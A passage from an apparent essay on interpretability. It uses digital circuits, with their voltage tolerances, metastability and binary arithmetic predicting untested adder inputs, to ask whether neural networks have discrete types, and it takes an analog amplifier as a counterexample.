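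This description has a stated tolerance and identifies the signals that may cause trouble, those between 0.8 and 2.0 volts. It can still fail when a memory circuit samples a signal just as the signal changes, because the circuit can then hover between 0 and 1 for an unpredictable time. Engineers still describe computers as having bits, although they can't completely prevent these failures. They allow extra time for the circuit to settle and calculate how rarely it will fail.

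The discrete description also predicts far more than anyone has measured. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible inputs, too many to test. The rules of binary arithmetic give the correct output for each, which a table of average voltages would not do. Types in a network would be similarly useful if they predicted the results of combinations that nobody had tried.

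The comparison doesn't show that networks have such types. Engineers can also use transistors to build an amplifier, whose output follows every small change in its input. One could label its voltages 0 and 1, but the labels would leave out most of what determines its output.
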